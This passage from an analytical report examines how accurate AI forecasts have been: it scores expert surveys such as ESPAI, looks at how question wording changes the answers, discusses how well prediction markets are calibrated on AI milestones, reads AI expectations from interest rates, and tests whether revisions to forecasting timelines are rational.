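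The errors in revenue forecasts don't yet contradict the GDP forecasts, because AI revenue is still small. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at about a thousandth of the world economy, so even a revenue forecast that was wrong by a factor of two makes little difference to total output. But if OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling their combined revenue every year from August 2026, they would be earning about $8.5 trillion a year by August 2030, and GDP growth of 2.5% would then be hard to believe. Either revenue growth will slow a great deal before then, or the GDP forecasts will turn out to be far too low.

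## How accurate are AI researchers about when milestones arrive?

Some of the best-known early AI researchers expected human-level machines decades too soon. Researchers surveyed by ESPAI in 2016 were about right on how many near-term milestones AI would reach by early 2023. Those surveyed in 2023 and 2024 thought AI would need roughly 30 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it took less than three. In every round, the answers depended so much on the question's wording that it is hard to say which forecast to score.

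### Predictions before the surveys

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so the forecast was 29 years too early. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. They still can't, so that forecast was at least 41 years too early. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. "Within a generation" is vague, but on any reasonable reading the deadline had passed by about 2000.

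These failures don't show that early researchers as a group were too optimistic. Machines still can't do every kind of work, so every forecast of full human-level AI that has come due was bound to be too early. Nobody can yet score a researcher who said in 1967 that it would take a century. This is the surprisingly-early bias in reverse, because only the most optimistic forecasts have come due.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala avoided part of this problem by studying predictions whether or not they had come due. Of the 95 dated predictions of human-level AI they studied, the oldest from around 1950, more than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If forecasters keep predicting the same wait for six decades, they probably aren't learning much from events.

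Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, later traced this result to a spreadsheet error. The column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person arrived at the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Because of the error, their study provides no evidence on whether experts do better. The clustering result doesn't depend on that column.

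Surveys began to replace collections of quotations soon afterwards. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports answers from four groups, dating back to 2012. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. It did not arrive by 2022, but that tells us almost nothing about the respondents' accuracy because they gave it only a 10% chance. Their mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, 41 years later than the median, because a few people gave very distant years.

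### Scoring the 2016 survey

ESPAI also asked about narrower tasks that might be achieved sooner. The 2016 round had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its 32 tasks included folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. Respondents estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

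*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the median answers with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. The definition gives laboratories a year to do the work, so Levermore used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. If the date for a 10% chance had passed by then but the date for a 50% chance had not, Levermore counted the forecast as 10%.

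| Forecast | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% (scored as 10%) | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The average Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The six milestones that AI reached despite a forecast of 10% each score 0.81, and together they account for about 70% of the total error.

Levermore's first version gave an average Brier score of 0.19. After readers challenged some of the judgements, Levermore decided that AI had not beaten the best players of the computer game StarCraft II, but could explain its moves in games clearly to a layman. The StarCraft decision did not affect the score, because the forecast was 50%. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so that milestone's score rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.8/32 = 0.025 to the average. Two more changes like that would make the experts' forecasts worse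 than answering 50% every time. One candidate is writing an essay that would earn high marks in a high-school history class. Levermore marked this as not reached, but some readers thought ChatGPT could already do it.

Levermore estimated that the experts had expected AI to reach about 9 milestones by then, and it had reached 10. To test for bias, Levermore rescored the forecasts with all the dates shifted. Multiplying the time to each milestone by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 gave 0.29. Both shifts made the score worse, as did smaller ones by a factor of 1.2.

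Rounding down, which Levermore worried had penalised the experts, made little difference. If we instead draw straight lines between the three points for each milestone, the expected number of milestones is 9.2 and the Brier score is 0.22.

The experts also had some idea of which milestones would come first. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones once, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. But someone who had known in advance that AI would reach 31% of the milestones, and had given each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

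Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics. Sorting the milestones into these two groups and using the straight-line forecasts shows how much the errors in one group offset those in the other.

| Type of milestone | Number | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, writing, explaining and coding | 7 | 1.7 | 5 |
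| Playing games and controlling robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 15 | 3.4 | 4 |

Errors also cancelled out in the early Metaculus forecasts, but Levermore saw this only after judging the outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than if the grouping had been chosen in advance.

The figure of ten may also be too low, because the survey asked what laboratories could do if they tried, but Levermore could only check what they had done in public. For example, the experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players of Angry Birds within six years. No AI had done so by 2023, probably because no leading laboratory had seriously tried. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. If the true number was 15, the experts would have clearly underestimated AI.

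Even if every judgement were correct, 32 milestones would be too few for a strong test. If the milestones were independent and the forecasts exactly right, chance alone could easily have put the number anywhere between 5 and 13. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over several decades.

### The 2022 and 2023 lists

The 2022 survey asked about the same tasks, and on a first look its forecasts seemed less accurate. One reader, who had independently judged the 2016 forecasts to be well calibrated, noticed that the 2022 respondents still expected several milestones to take about five years. ChatGPT reached some of them a few months after the survey. Levermore agreed that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad, including some that predicted a wait for milestones AI had already reached by Levermore's count. The respondents may not have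 known what AI could do outside their specialities, or they may have read the milestones more strictly than Levermore did. Nobody in that exchange calculated a full score for the 2022 forecasts.

The good result for 2016 may have been luck. It also isn't independent of the 2022 result, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 affected both. The release made the 2016 forecasts more accurate, since researchers had expected some progress of that kind by then, and made the 2022 forecasts less accurate.

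The 2023 list has 39 tasks, including the 32 old ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers gave most of the 39 at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected by 2028 included building a website that processes payments, fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a popular musician's own work. Most of the median dates are years away, but researchers can already compare the number of tasks expected by a given date with the number AI can do by then.

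### When two questions should have the same answer

Some errors are visible without waiting for any outcome. If two forecasts of the same event disagree, they can't both be right.

ESPAI asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls HLMI. Others forecast when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. But in the 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

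The forecasts are therefore 69 years apart in the wrong order. If both events happen in the same year, at least one date will be wrong by 34 years or more, and that minimum rises if full automation comes first. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports that the median respondent put the 50% date for full automation a century away.

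ESPAI randomly assigned each person to one question or the other, so no individual contradicted themselves. But two large random samples from the same group of researchers should give similar answers to similar questions. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons why they didn't. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question on full automation came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when companies would adopt the machines instead of when the machines could exist.

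A second difference in wording doubles the forecast waiting time even when the event is the same. ESPAI gives half of the respondents three probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half three years and asks for the probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates show the same effect. Among respondents asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

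The wording of the questions complicates any attempt to score the survey, because people asked for years tend to give earlier forecasts than people asked for probabilities. Levermore used only the answers given as years. In the 2016 survey, those answers gave AI a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song within ten years, while the people asked for probabilities gave it 27.5%. If AI has reached that milestone by the ten-year mark, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.53. But when Levermore compared the two versions for ten of the near-term forecasts, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts in only five cases, the same in three and earlier in two.

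Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers, treating the task and occupation questions as two versions of one question and weighting them equally. The reanalysis also uses the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the average, and its curves pass exactly through each person's three answers, which the original curves often missed.

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
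| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the paper.)

The combined curve starts later than the HLMI curve and then rises faster. Much of this comes from using the median instead of an average. In an average, people who think full automation will never happen keep the curve low for centuries, which is why the original 80% date is 2843. The median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and found that the new way of drawing curves barely affects the totals.

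Combining the questions gives 2073, a compromise between two groups who disagree, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction. But combining them does make it harder to quote only the more convenient date. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

Respondents also disagreed more widely than the curve shows. A quarter gave full automation less than a 1% chance of being feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

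Wording seems to affect forecasts much more than who takes the survey. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found that people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others and were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. But even if half of all AI researchers had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would move an average date by less than a year. Citation counts and years of experience had no significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey's methods but says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

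### Mathematics

ESPAI's largest known error was in mathematics. The 2023 survey asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to solve one without more help from people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, by about 2050, which was the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. Todd reports that the median date among the 2024 survey's 1,580 respondents was about 2054.

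In September 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The forecast of 2054 was therefore about 28 years too late. It is debatable whether the solution meets the condition that people gave no further help, but Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

LEAP's median expert in 2025 seems to have done much better, giving a 60% chance by 2040. Part of the difference is the wording, since Murphy and colleagues also counted cases where AI "substantially" assisted in a solution. But if the yearly chance is constant over those 15 years, it is only about 6%, so these experts would also have been surprised to see a solution in 2026.

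Panelists who gave high probabilities pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its progress on FrontierMath. Those who gave low ones replied that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Todd had also expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI forecasts, called that "pure fantasy".

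One early arrival can't show whether AI researchers were biased about AI in general, because of the surprisingly-early bias. If a perfect forecaster gave 39 independent milestones a median of 30 years each, with a constant yearly chance of arrival, there would still be an 80% chance that at least one arrived within 21 months, the time from the 2024 survey to the September solution.

The mathematics result is still evidence of something, because people didn't single it out only in hindsight. ESPAI and LEAP had both included questions about Millennium problems. A forecaster with a median of five years would have given a solution in that period about a 22% chance, roughly five times the chance given by a forecaster with a median of 30 years. That is a good reason to trust the second forecaster less on mathematics, but a much weaker reason to correct their forecasts about robots, which may depend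 on different advances.

Several mathematical successes are not independent surprises. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in the top journals. An AI that can solve famous open problems is probably also close to proving such theorems, so if the forecast for one was wrong, the forecast for the other very likely was too.

### Counting every milestone

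A fairer test of general bias uses every milestone on the list, including those AI hasn't reached. The researcher adds up each milestone's forecast probability of arriving by a chosen date and compares the total with the number reached by then.

Levermore's comparison of 9 expected milestones with 10 reached was a test of this kind. It can now be repeated with more data, since the 2016 survey reached its ten-year mark in August 2026. Many of its milestones had median forecasts of exactly ten years, and drawing straight lines between the medians as before gives an expected total of about 18 of the 32 milestones reached by then.

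Mathematics hardly affects that total. The 2016 respondents gave AI about a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2026 and about a 7% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. These two milestones add only 0.17 to the expected number reached, but they add two to the actual number if AI has done both. The respondents also gave a 90% chance that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, so if robots can't, that miss offsets about half of the excess from mathematics.

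The milestones aren't independent, because one better method can bring several of them within reach. If they were, 14 to 23 arrivals would be consistent with accurate forecasts, but a correlation of just 0.1 between each pair widens that range to roughly 9 to 28. AI had reached ten milestones by Levermore's count in February 2023, so this test would not reject the 2016 forecasts even if AI had made no progress since then.

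## Do prediction markets price AI milestones efficiently?

Traders lose money when their forecasts are wrong and survey respondents don't, so market prices ought to be more accurate than survey forecasts. On most subjects, market prices are close to the true probabilities. But none of three large 2026 studies of market accuracy reports separate results for AI contracts, and prices tend to be least reliable for distant, unlikely events, which include many AI milestones.

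### From price to probability

Suppose an AI milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by a deadline four years away, and a contract pays $1 on that date if it does. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay no more than

0.30 / 1.05⁴ ≈ $0.247.

A price of 24.7 cents understates the probability by about 5 percentage points, even if the trader knew the exact probability.

The price doesn't have to settle at 24.7 cents, though, because on exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, the buyer of "yes" and the buyer of "no" together put up the full dollar. "No" has a 70% chance, so it is worth 57.6 cents today, and a trader who knows the true chance will buy it only if "yes" costs more than 100 − 57.6 = 42.4 cents. At any price between 24.7 and 42.4 cents, that trader does better by leaving the money in the bank and so has no reason to correct the price.

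| True chance | Prices nobody would correct, one year ahead | Four years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9 to 7.6 cents | 2.5 to 20.2 cents |
| 30% | 28.6 to 33.3 cents | 24.7 to 42.4 cents |
| 97% | 92.4 to 97.1 cents | 79.8 to 97.5 cents |

For unlikely events, nearly all of the range is above the true chance. A contract on a milestone four years away with a 3% chance of happening could therefore trade at 15 cents for a long time. Some exchanges, including Kalshi, have paid interest on open positions, which narrows these ranges, but trading fees widen them.

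### Long shots

Gamblers tend to overpay for long shots and underpay for favourites, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias that researchers documented at racetracks as early as the 1940s. It also affects political betting. Undark (2026) describes a 2008 paper in which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien found that markets sometimes overvalued underdogs in American elections.

Long shots can be overpriced even if traders' estimates are right on average. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a price need not equal traders' average belief. In an invented example, 100 traders have $100 each, and their estimates of a milestone's chance are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, for an average of 20%. Everyone whose estimate is above the price spends all their money on "yes", and everyone else spends all of it on "no". The price settles at 28.6 cents, where about 29 traders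 buy "yes", the other 71 buy "no", and each side can buy about 10,000 contracts. That is almost 9 points above the average estimate, because "yes" contracts cost less than "no" contracts and so fewer traders can buy as many. The gap shrinks if traders bet more cautiously.

In the calibration regression, this bias appears as a slope above 1. Le found that slopes on Kalshi tend to be higher for contracts further from closing. The last column of the table converts a price of 30 cents into a probability using only the slope.

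| Subject | Slope in the last hour | 1 to 2 days before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over a month before | What 30 cents implies over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 19% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 19% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 24% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 27% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 24% |
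| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 31% |

The interest traders forgo while their money is tied up can't explain all of this. At 5% a year, a month's interest is only about 0.4%, so it matters mainly for contracts with many months to run. Le lists other possible causes, including a taste for risk and misjudged probabilities, but doesn't choose between them.

The millions of trades also contain less evidence than they seem to, because trades on the same event share one outcome. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors became roughly 50 times larger, as if the sample were 2,500 times smaller. About half of the variation in the slopes is noise.

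None of the six subjects Le compared is technology. Polymarket's contracts on technology launches fall into a miscellaneous group, 42.5% of its markets, which Le left out. The average slope may not apply to AI, because Le's model poorly predicted the slopes of subjects it hadn't been fitted to. Le also dropped trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the study can't show how markets price the least likely milestones.

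### A million forecasts

The largest of the three studies does include technology. *The knowability of the future* (2026; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, analysed 1,014,122 forecasts on 12 subjects over ten years, from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. Overall, events that the platforms gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when much of the relevant information didn't exist yet.

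But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

The technology result seems to contradict the benchmark forecasts that turned out too low. The favourite-longshot bias may be part of the explanation, because long shots will dominate the average if most technology contracts concern unlikely events. Le's average slope for contracts more than a month from closing is 1.32, which implies that events priced at 20 cents happen only about 14% of the time. Technology is also a much wider category than AI and can include product launches, which companies often delay. Traders could therefore be too optimistic about launch dates even if they are too pessimistic about benchmark scores.

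The study used only settled contracts, which may over-represent events that happened surprisingly early, so the true overestimation in technology contracts may be larger than the study found.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writes of the markets' overall calibration, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a weak standard, since a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Kalshi comes fairly close to pricing everything at 50%. Of 347,373 Kalshi contracts in one data set, 88% were priced between 45 and 50 cents halfway through their lives, many of them short-term bets that are close to coin flips by design. Decker therefore compares markets with other forecasts by Brier score, and finds that the markets consistently beat all of them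 except sports betting odds.

### Hypermind's markets

The Kalshi figures come from Servan-Schreiber (2026), *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, which examines all 1,141 markets that Hypermind settled between May 2014 and July 2026. Hypermind's traders use play money, and the best of them share a few thousand euros a year in prizes. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, so he has an interest in the result, but he published the trading data.

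Hypermind's prices halfway through a market missed the true frequencies by 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Hypermind's error is within the range that chance would produce in a sample of its size. Its average Brier score was 0.119. On contracts about comparable events, Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151, after adjusting for Hypermind's mix of subjects. Because the platforms' questions differed, Servan-Schreiber concludes only that they are about equally accurate.

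Science, technology and health make up 4% of Hypermind's markets, about 46, and only some of those can be about AI. The comparison set has about 28 such contracts from Polymarket, with a Brier score of 0.103, and about 37 from Kalshi, with a score of 0.192. These samples are too small, and the questions too different, to show which exchange forecasts technology better, let alone AI.

Hypermind's history shows why a platform's overall record is a poor guide to its accuracy on AI. It hosted Steinhardt's 2021 contest, in which the MATH and MMLU results landed far into the tails of the forecasts, though the contest asked for probability distributions instead of running a market.

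### Contracts on AI

AI is a small part of the real-money markets. Asterisk (2026) counts dozens of AI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million traded on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date, compared with $144 million on tariffs. The article's author, who runs a forecasting company and used to work at Metaculus, thinks the AI contracts are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy, but doesn't measure their bias.

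Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI models show how hard it would be to test whether prediction markets are efficient. The contracts depend on rankings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. If the leader changes four times a year, someone who always bets on the current leader will win 48 weeks out of 52. A price of 92 cents on the leader would then be well calibrated, even if traders had no idea when the next change was coming. A year of contracts would include only four changes on which to test the traders' foresight.

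Prices can stay wrong when trading is thin. If a contract worth 40 cents sells for 30 cents, but only 300 are on offer, correcting the price earns $30 on average, which won't pay for an afternoon of research. Asterisk gives an example from Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19, which averaged $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave Germany a 3% chance of exceeding 35,000 cases in a late December week, and it did.

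Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, Asterisk found that those with more trading were more accurate, but it found no clear relationship among shorter ones. Heavily traded contracts may be about easier events, so Decker looked at extra money that had reached markets by luck. Polymarket traders who win a bet tend to spend their winnings on the kinds of market they already use. A winning bet on an election can therefore send money into New York weather contracts, for example, for reasons unrelated to the weather. This extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run, which Decker takes as a sign that the markets were already efficient. But the money came from people who were already trading, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if AI experts joined a market that had none.

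A market's design can also improve its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) compared markets where traders must find each other with markets where a program always offers to buy and sell, and adjusts its price after each trade. The markets run by a program were more accurate, especially on questions with little activity.

### What exactly does the contract pay for?

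Traders price the outcome under the contract's rules, which may differ from the event other people care about. In 2025, people traded well over $100 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket and matching trousers that many news outlets called a suit, but holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote on Polymarket's disputes, settled the contract as "no".

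AI milestones are usually harder to define than a suit. Imagine a contract on whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence this year. A trader sees a 10% chance that the company builds it, a 60% chance that it would announce it if so, and a 5% chance that it would make the announcement anyway. The contract is worth

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5 cents.

Of that price, 4.5 cents reflects the chance of an announcement without the technology. If the price rises to 15 cents, an observer can't tell whether traders expect faster progress or bolder marketing. The Navier–Stokes solution raises a similar problem, because a contract that required AI to work without human help would have depended on how much help the judges considered too much.

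### Metaculus without money

Metaculus has a longer record on AI than the exchanges do, and its users forecast instead of trading. In 2023, Metaculus analysed all 152 of its settled AI questions, 64 of them yes/no and 88 asking for a number or date. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the forecasts on both kinds were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average across all subjects.

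Forecasts on AI questions may score worse only because the questions are harder to predict. A perfect forecaster's Brier score averages 0.25 on events that each have a 50% chance, and 0.09 on events that each have a 10% chance. Metaculus was replying to an earlier study that had found worse scores on a smaller set of AI questions, particularly those where the forecast changed often. That pattern could come from inefficient updating or from news that kept changing. A still earlier study of 64 settled questions, from July 2021, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did.

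More forecasters didn't clearly improve accuracy either. In the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, and accuracy was unrelated to how many did.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that accurate forecasts don't require money. Scientific American describes a two-year tournament whose organisers randomly assigned people to trade in a market or to state probabilities directly. The combined forecasts of those who stated probabilities had errors 10% to 20% smaller than the market's, over almost 300 questions, mostly on geopolitics. Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and team forecasts were about equally accurate, and that small groups of top performers beat larger crowds under both systems. Nobody has run the same experiment on a large set of AI questions.

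### Interest rates and share prices as forecasts

Thin trading isn't a problem in the bond market. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates carry an implicit forecast of AI. People who expect AI to make them far richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. A standard version of the theory is

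*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 1.5% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.5%. If everyone expects growth of 20%, it is 21%.

A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner if by then everyone is dead, or so rich that the money hardly matters. If investors put the chance of this at *q*, they will pay only 1 − *q* times as much for the bond as they otherwise would, which raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − *q*)/30. A 50% chance adds 2.3 percentage points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought that rates in early 2023 were far too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within 30 years. In a later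 paper they reported that interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

This method is much better at ruling out confident expectations than at measuring small probabilities. A 10% chance adds about 0.35 points to the return and a 2% chance adds 0.07, a difference that ordinary news about government borrowing can easily hide.

One objection is that AI might lower interest rates by raising saving, since workers may put more money aside if they expect the gains to go to a few owners and fear for their own jobs. Another is that people who think the market is wrong may be unable to correct it. They can bet against long-term bonds, but they profit only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. Someone who expects extinction can gain only by borrowing and spending now, and banks limit how much people can borrow. Large funds face looser limits, so this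 objection is stronger for households than for the market as a whole.

The method also measures expectations about growth and survival rather than milestones. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any visible effect on GDP, so an investor could have predicted this milestone exactly and still expected ordinary interest rates.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested how bonds react to AI news. Long-term rates fell, on average, around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. If the theory linking rates to investors' expectations is right, investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. That would be a surprising reaction to better models, unless investors had expected the models to be better still.

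Share prices are even harder to interpret. In a simple model, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, *r* − *g* is 1% whatever the growth rate, so faster growth doesn't change the price. With γ at 2, a rise in growth from 1.5% to 5% cuts the price from 40 times the dividend to about 17 times, because the higher interest rate outweighs the higher dividends. AI companies' shares can still rise sharply if investors expect those firms to take profits from others, but that expectation could be right even if AI milestones arrive late.

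## Do revisions of AI timelines look rational?

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until it arrives, but forecasters have revised their dates many times, and we can use those revisions to check whether they respond well to new evidence. Some dates have moved by decades. Rational forecasters could have made most of these revisions, and most series of forecasts are too short to support a stronger conclusion. The best test so far comes from Metaculus, where forecasts on about 1,000 yes/no questions show only slight signs of slow updating.

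### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, but already knows that they will say 70% next month. They should say 70% now. A rational forecaster's probability today is therefore the average of the probabilities they might hold next, each weighted by how likely it is:

*p*ₜ = E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *I*ₜ],

where *I*ₜ is the information available at time *t*. A sequence with this property is a martingale. Rational forecasts of an average, such as the expected score on a benchmark, have the same property.

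The rule requires only that the expected change be zero, so a rational forecast can jump by 50 points in a day if the news is big enough.

The rule also doesn't apply to every way of expressing a belief. Suppose a 10% forecast will soon become either 19% or 1%, with equal chances. The average is still 10%, so the forecast is rational. But its log odds are now −2.20 and will become either −1.45 or −4.60, which average −3.02. Anyone who tested the log odds would wrongly conclude that the forecast was irrational. Medians don't follow the rule either, which matters because most AI timelines are medians.

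### Does one revision predict the next?

Nordhaus turned the rule into a test in 1987. The researcher takes a series of forecasts of the same event and regresses each revision on the one before:

revision = *a* + λ × previous revision.

If the forecasts are efficient, λ is zero. A positive λ means that forecasters revise too little at first and then keep revising in the same direction.

In an invented example, a group expects a benchmark score of 40 at the end of the year. A strong new model comes out in February, and anyone who fully accounted for it would now expect 52. But the group's average forecast rises only to 46 in March, 49 in April and 50.5 in May. Each revision is half the size of the previous one, so λ is 0.5, and an observer in April could have predicted the rise in May.

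Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of the 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated.

The test doesn't need outcomes, so researchers could apply it to forecasts of human-level AI decades before such AI arrives. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) applied it to 188,639 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. The paper compared each three-month revision with the one from the previous three months, so that the two didn't overlap. For the average forecast close to the end of the year, λ was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones. λ was much lower for individual forecasters.

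### Why a group can lag when its members don't

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used a related test that does need outcomes. They regressed the error of the average forecast on its latest revision:

outcome − average forecast = *c* + β × revision.

In the invented example, the average forecast rises by 6 points in March, to 46. If the final score is 52, the forecast is still 6 points too low, so β is 1. A positive β means that when the average forecast rises, it usually hasn't risen enough.

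For professional forecasts of American inflation from 1969 to 2010, β was 1.23. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's models, β equals λ/(1 − λ), so λ was about 0.55 and the average forecast moved less than halfway towards the rational one each quarter.

A group's average forecast can update slowly even if every forecaster is rational. Some people may update only occasionally, in this case every six or seven months on average. Or everyone may update all the time but see different, unreliable pieces of evidence, and sensibly give each one limited weight. Averaging their forecasts cancels out the errors in the evidence, but the average still moves too little. So a positive slope for a group's average suggests that the group updates slowly, but not that its members are irrational. A less innocent possibility is that forecasters make small revisions to avoid looking inconsistent.

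Groups don't always update their forecasts slowly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little sign of a lag after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which everyone noticed. A crowd might similarly react faster to ChatGPT than to a year of gradual improvement in AI models. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also note that forecasts several years ahead depend more on people's theories than on who has seen the latest data. Two researchers can read all the same papers and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, so slow updating in one-year inflation forecasts is weak evidence about AI timelines.

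### Do forecasters change their minds too much?

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) compare how much forecasters change their minds with how much certainty they gain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

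For example, suppose AI needs two breakthroughs to reach a milestone. Each has an independent 50% chance, and forecasters learn the outcomes one after the other. The forecast starts at 25%.

| What happens | Chance | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first breakthrough fails | 50% | 25%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| The first succeeds and the second fails | 25% | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
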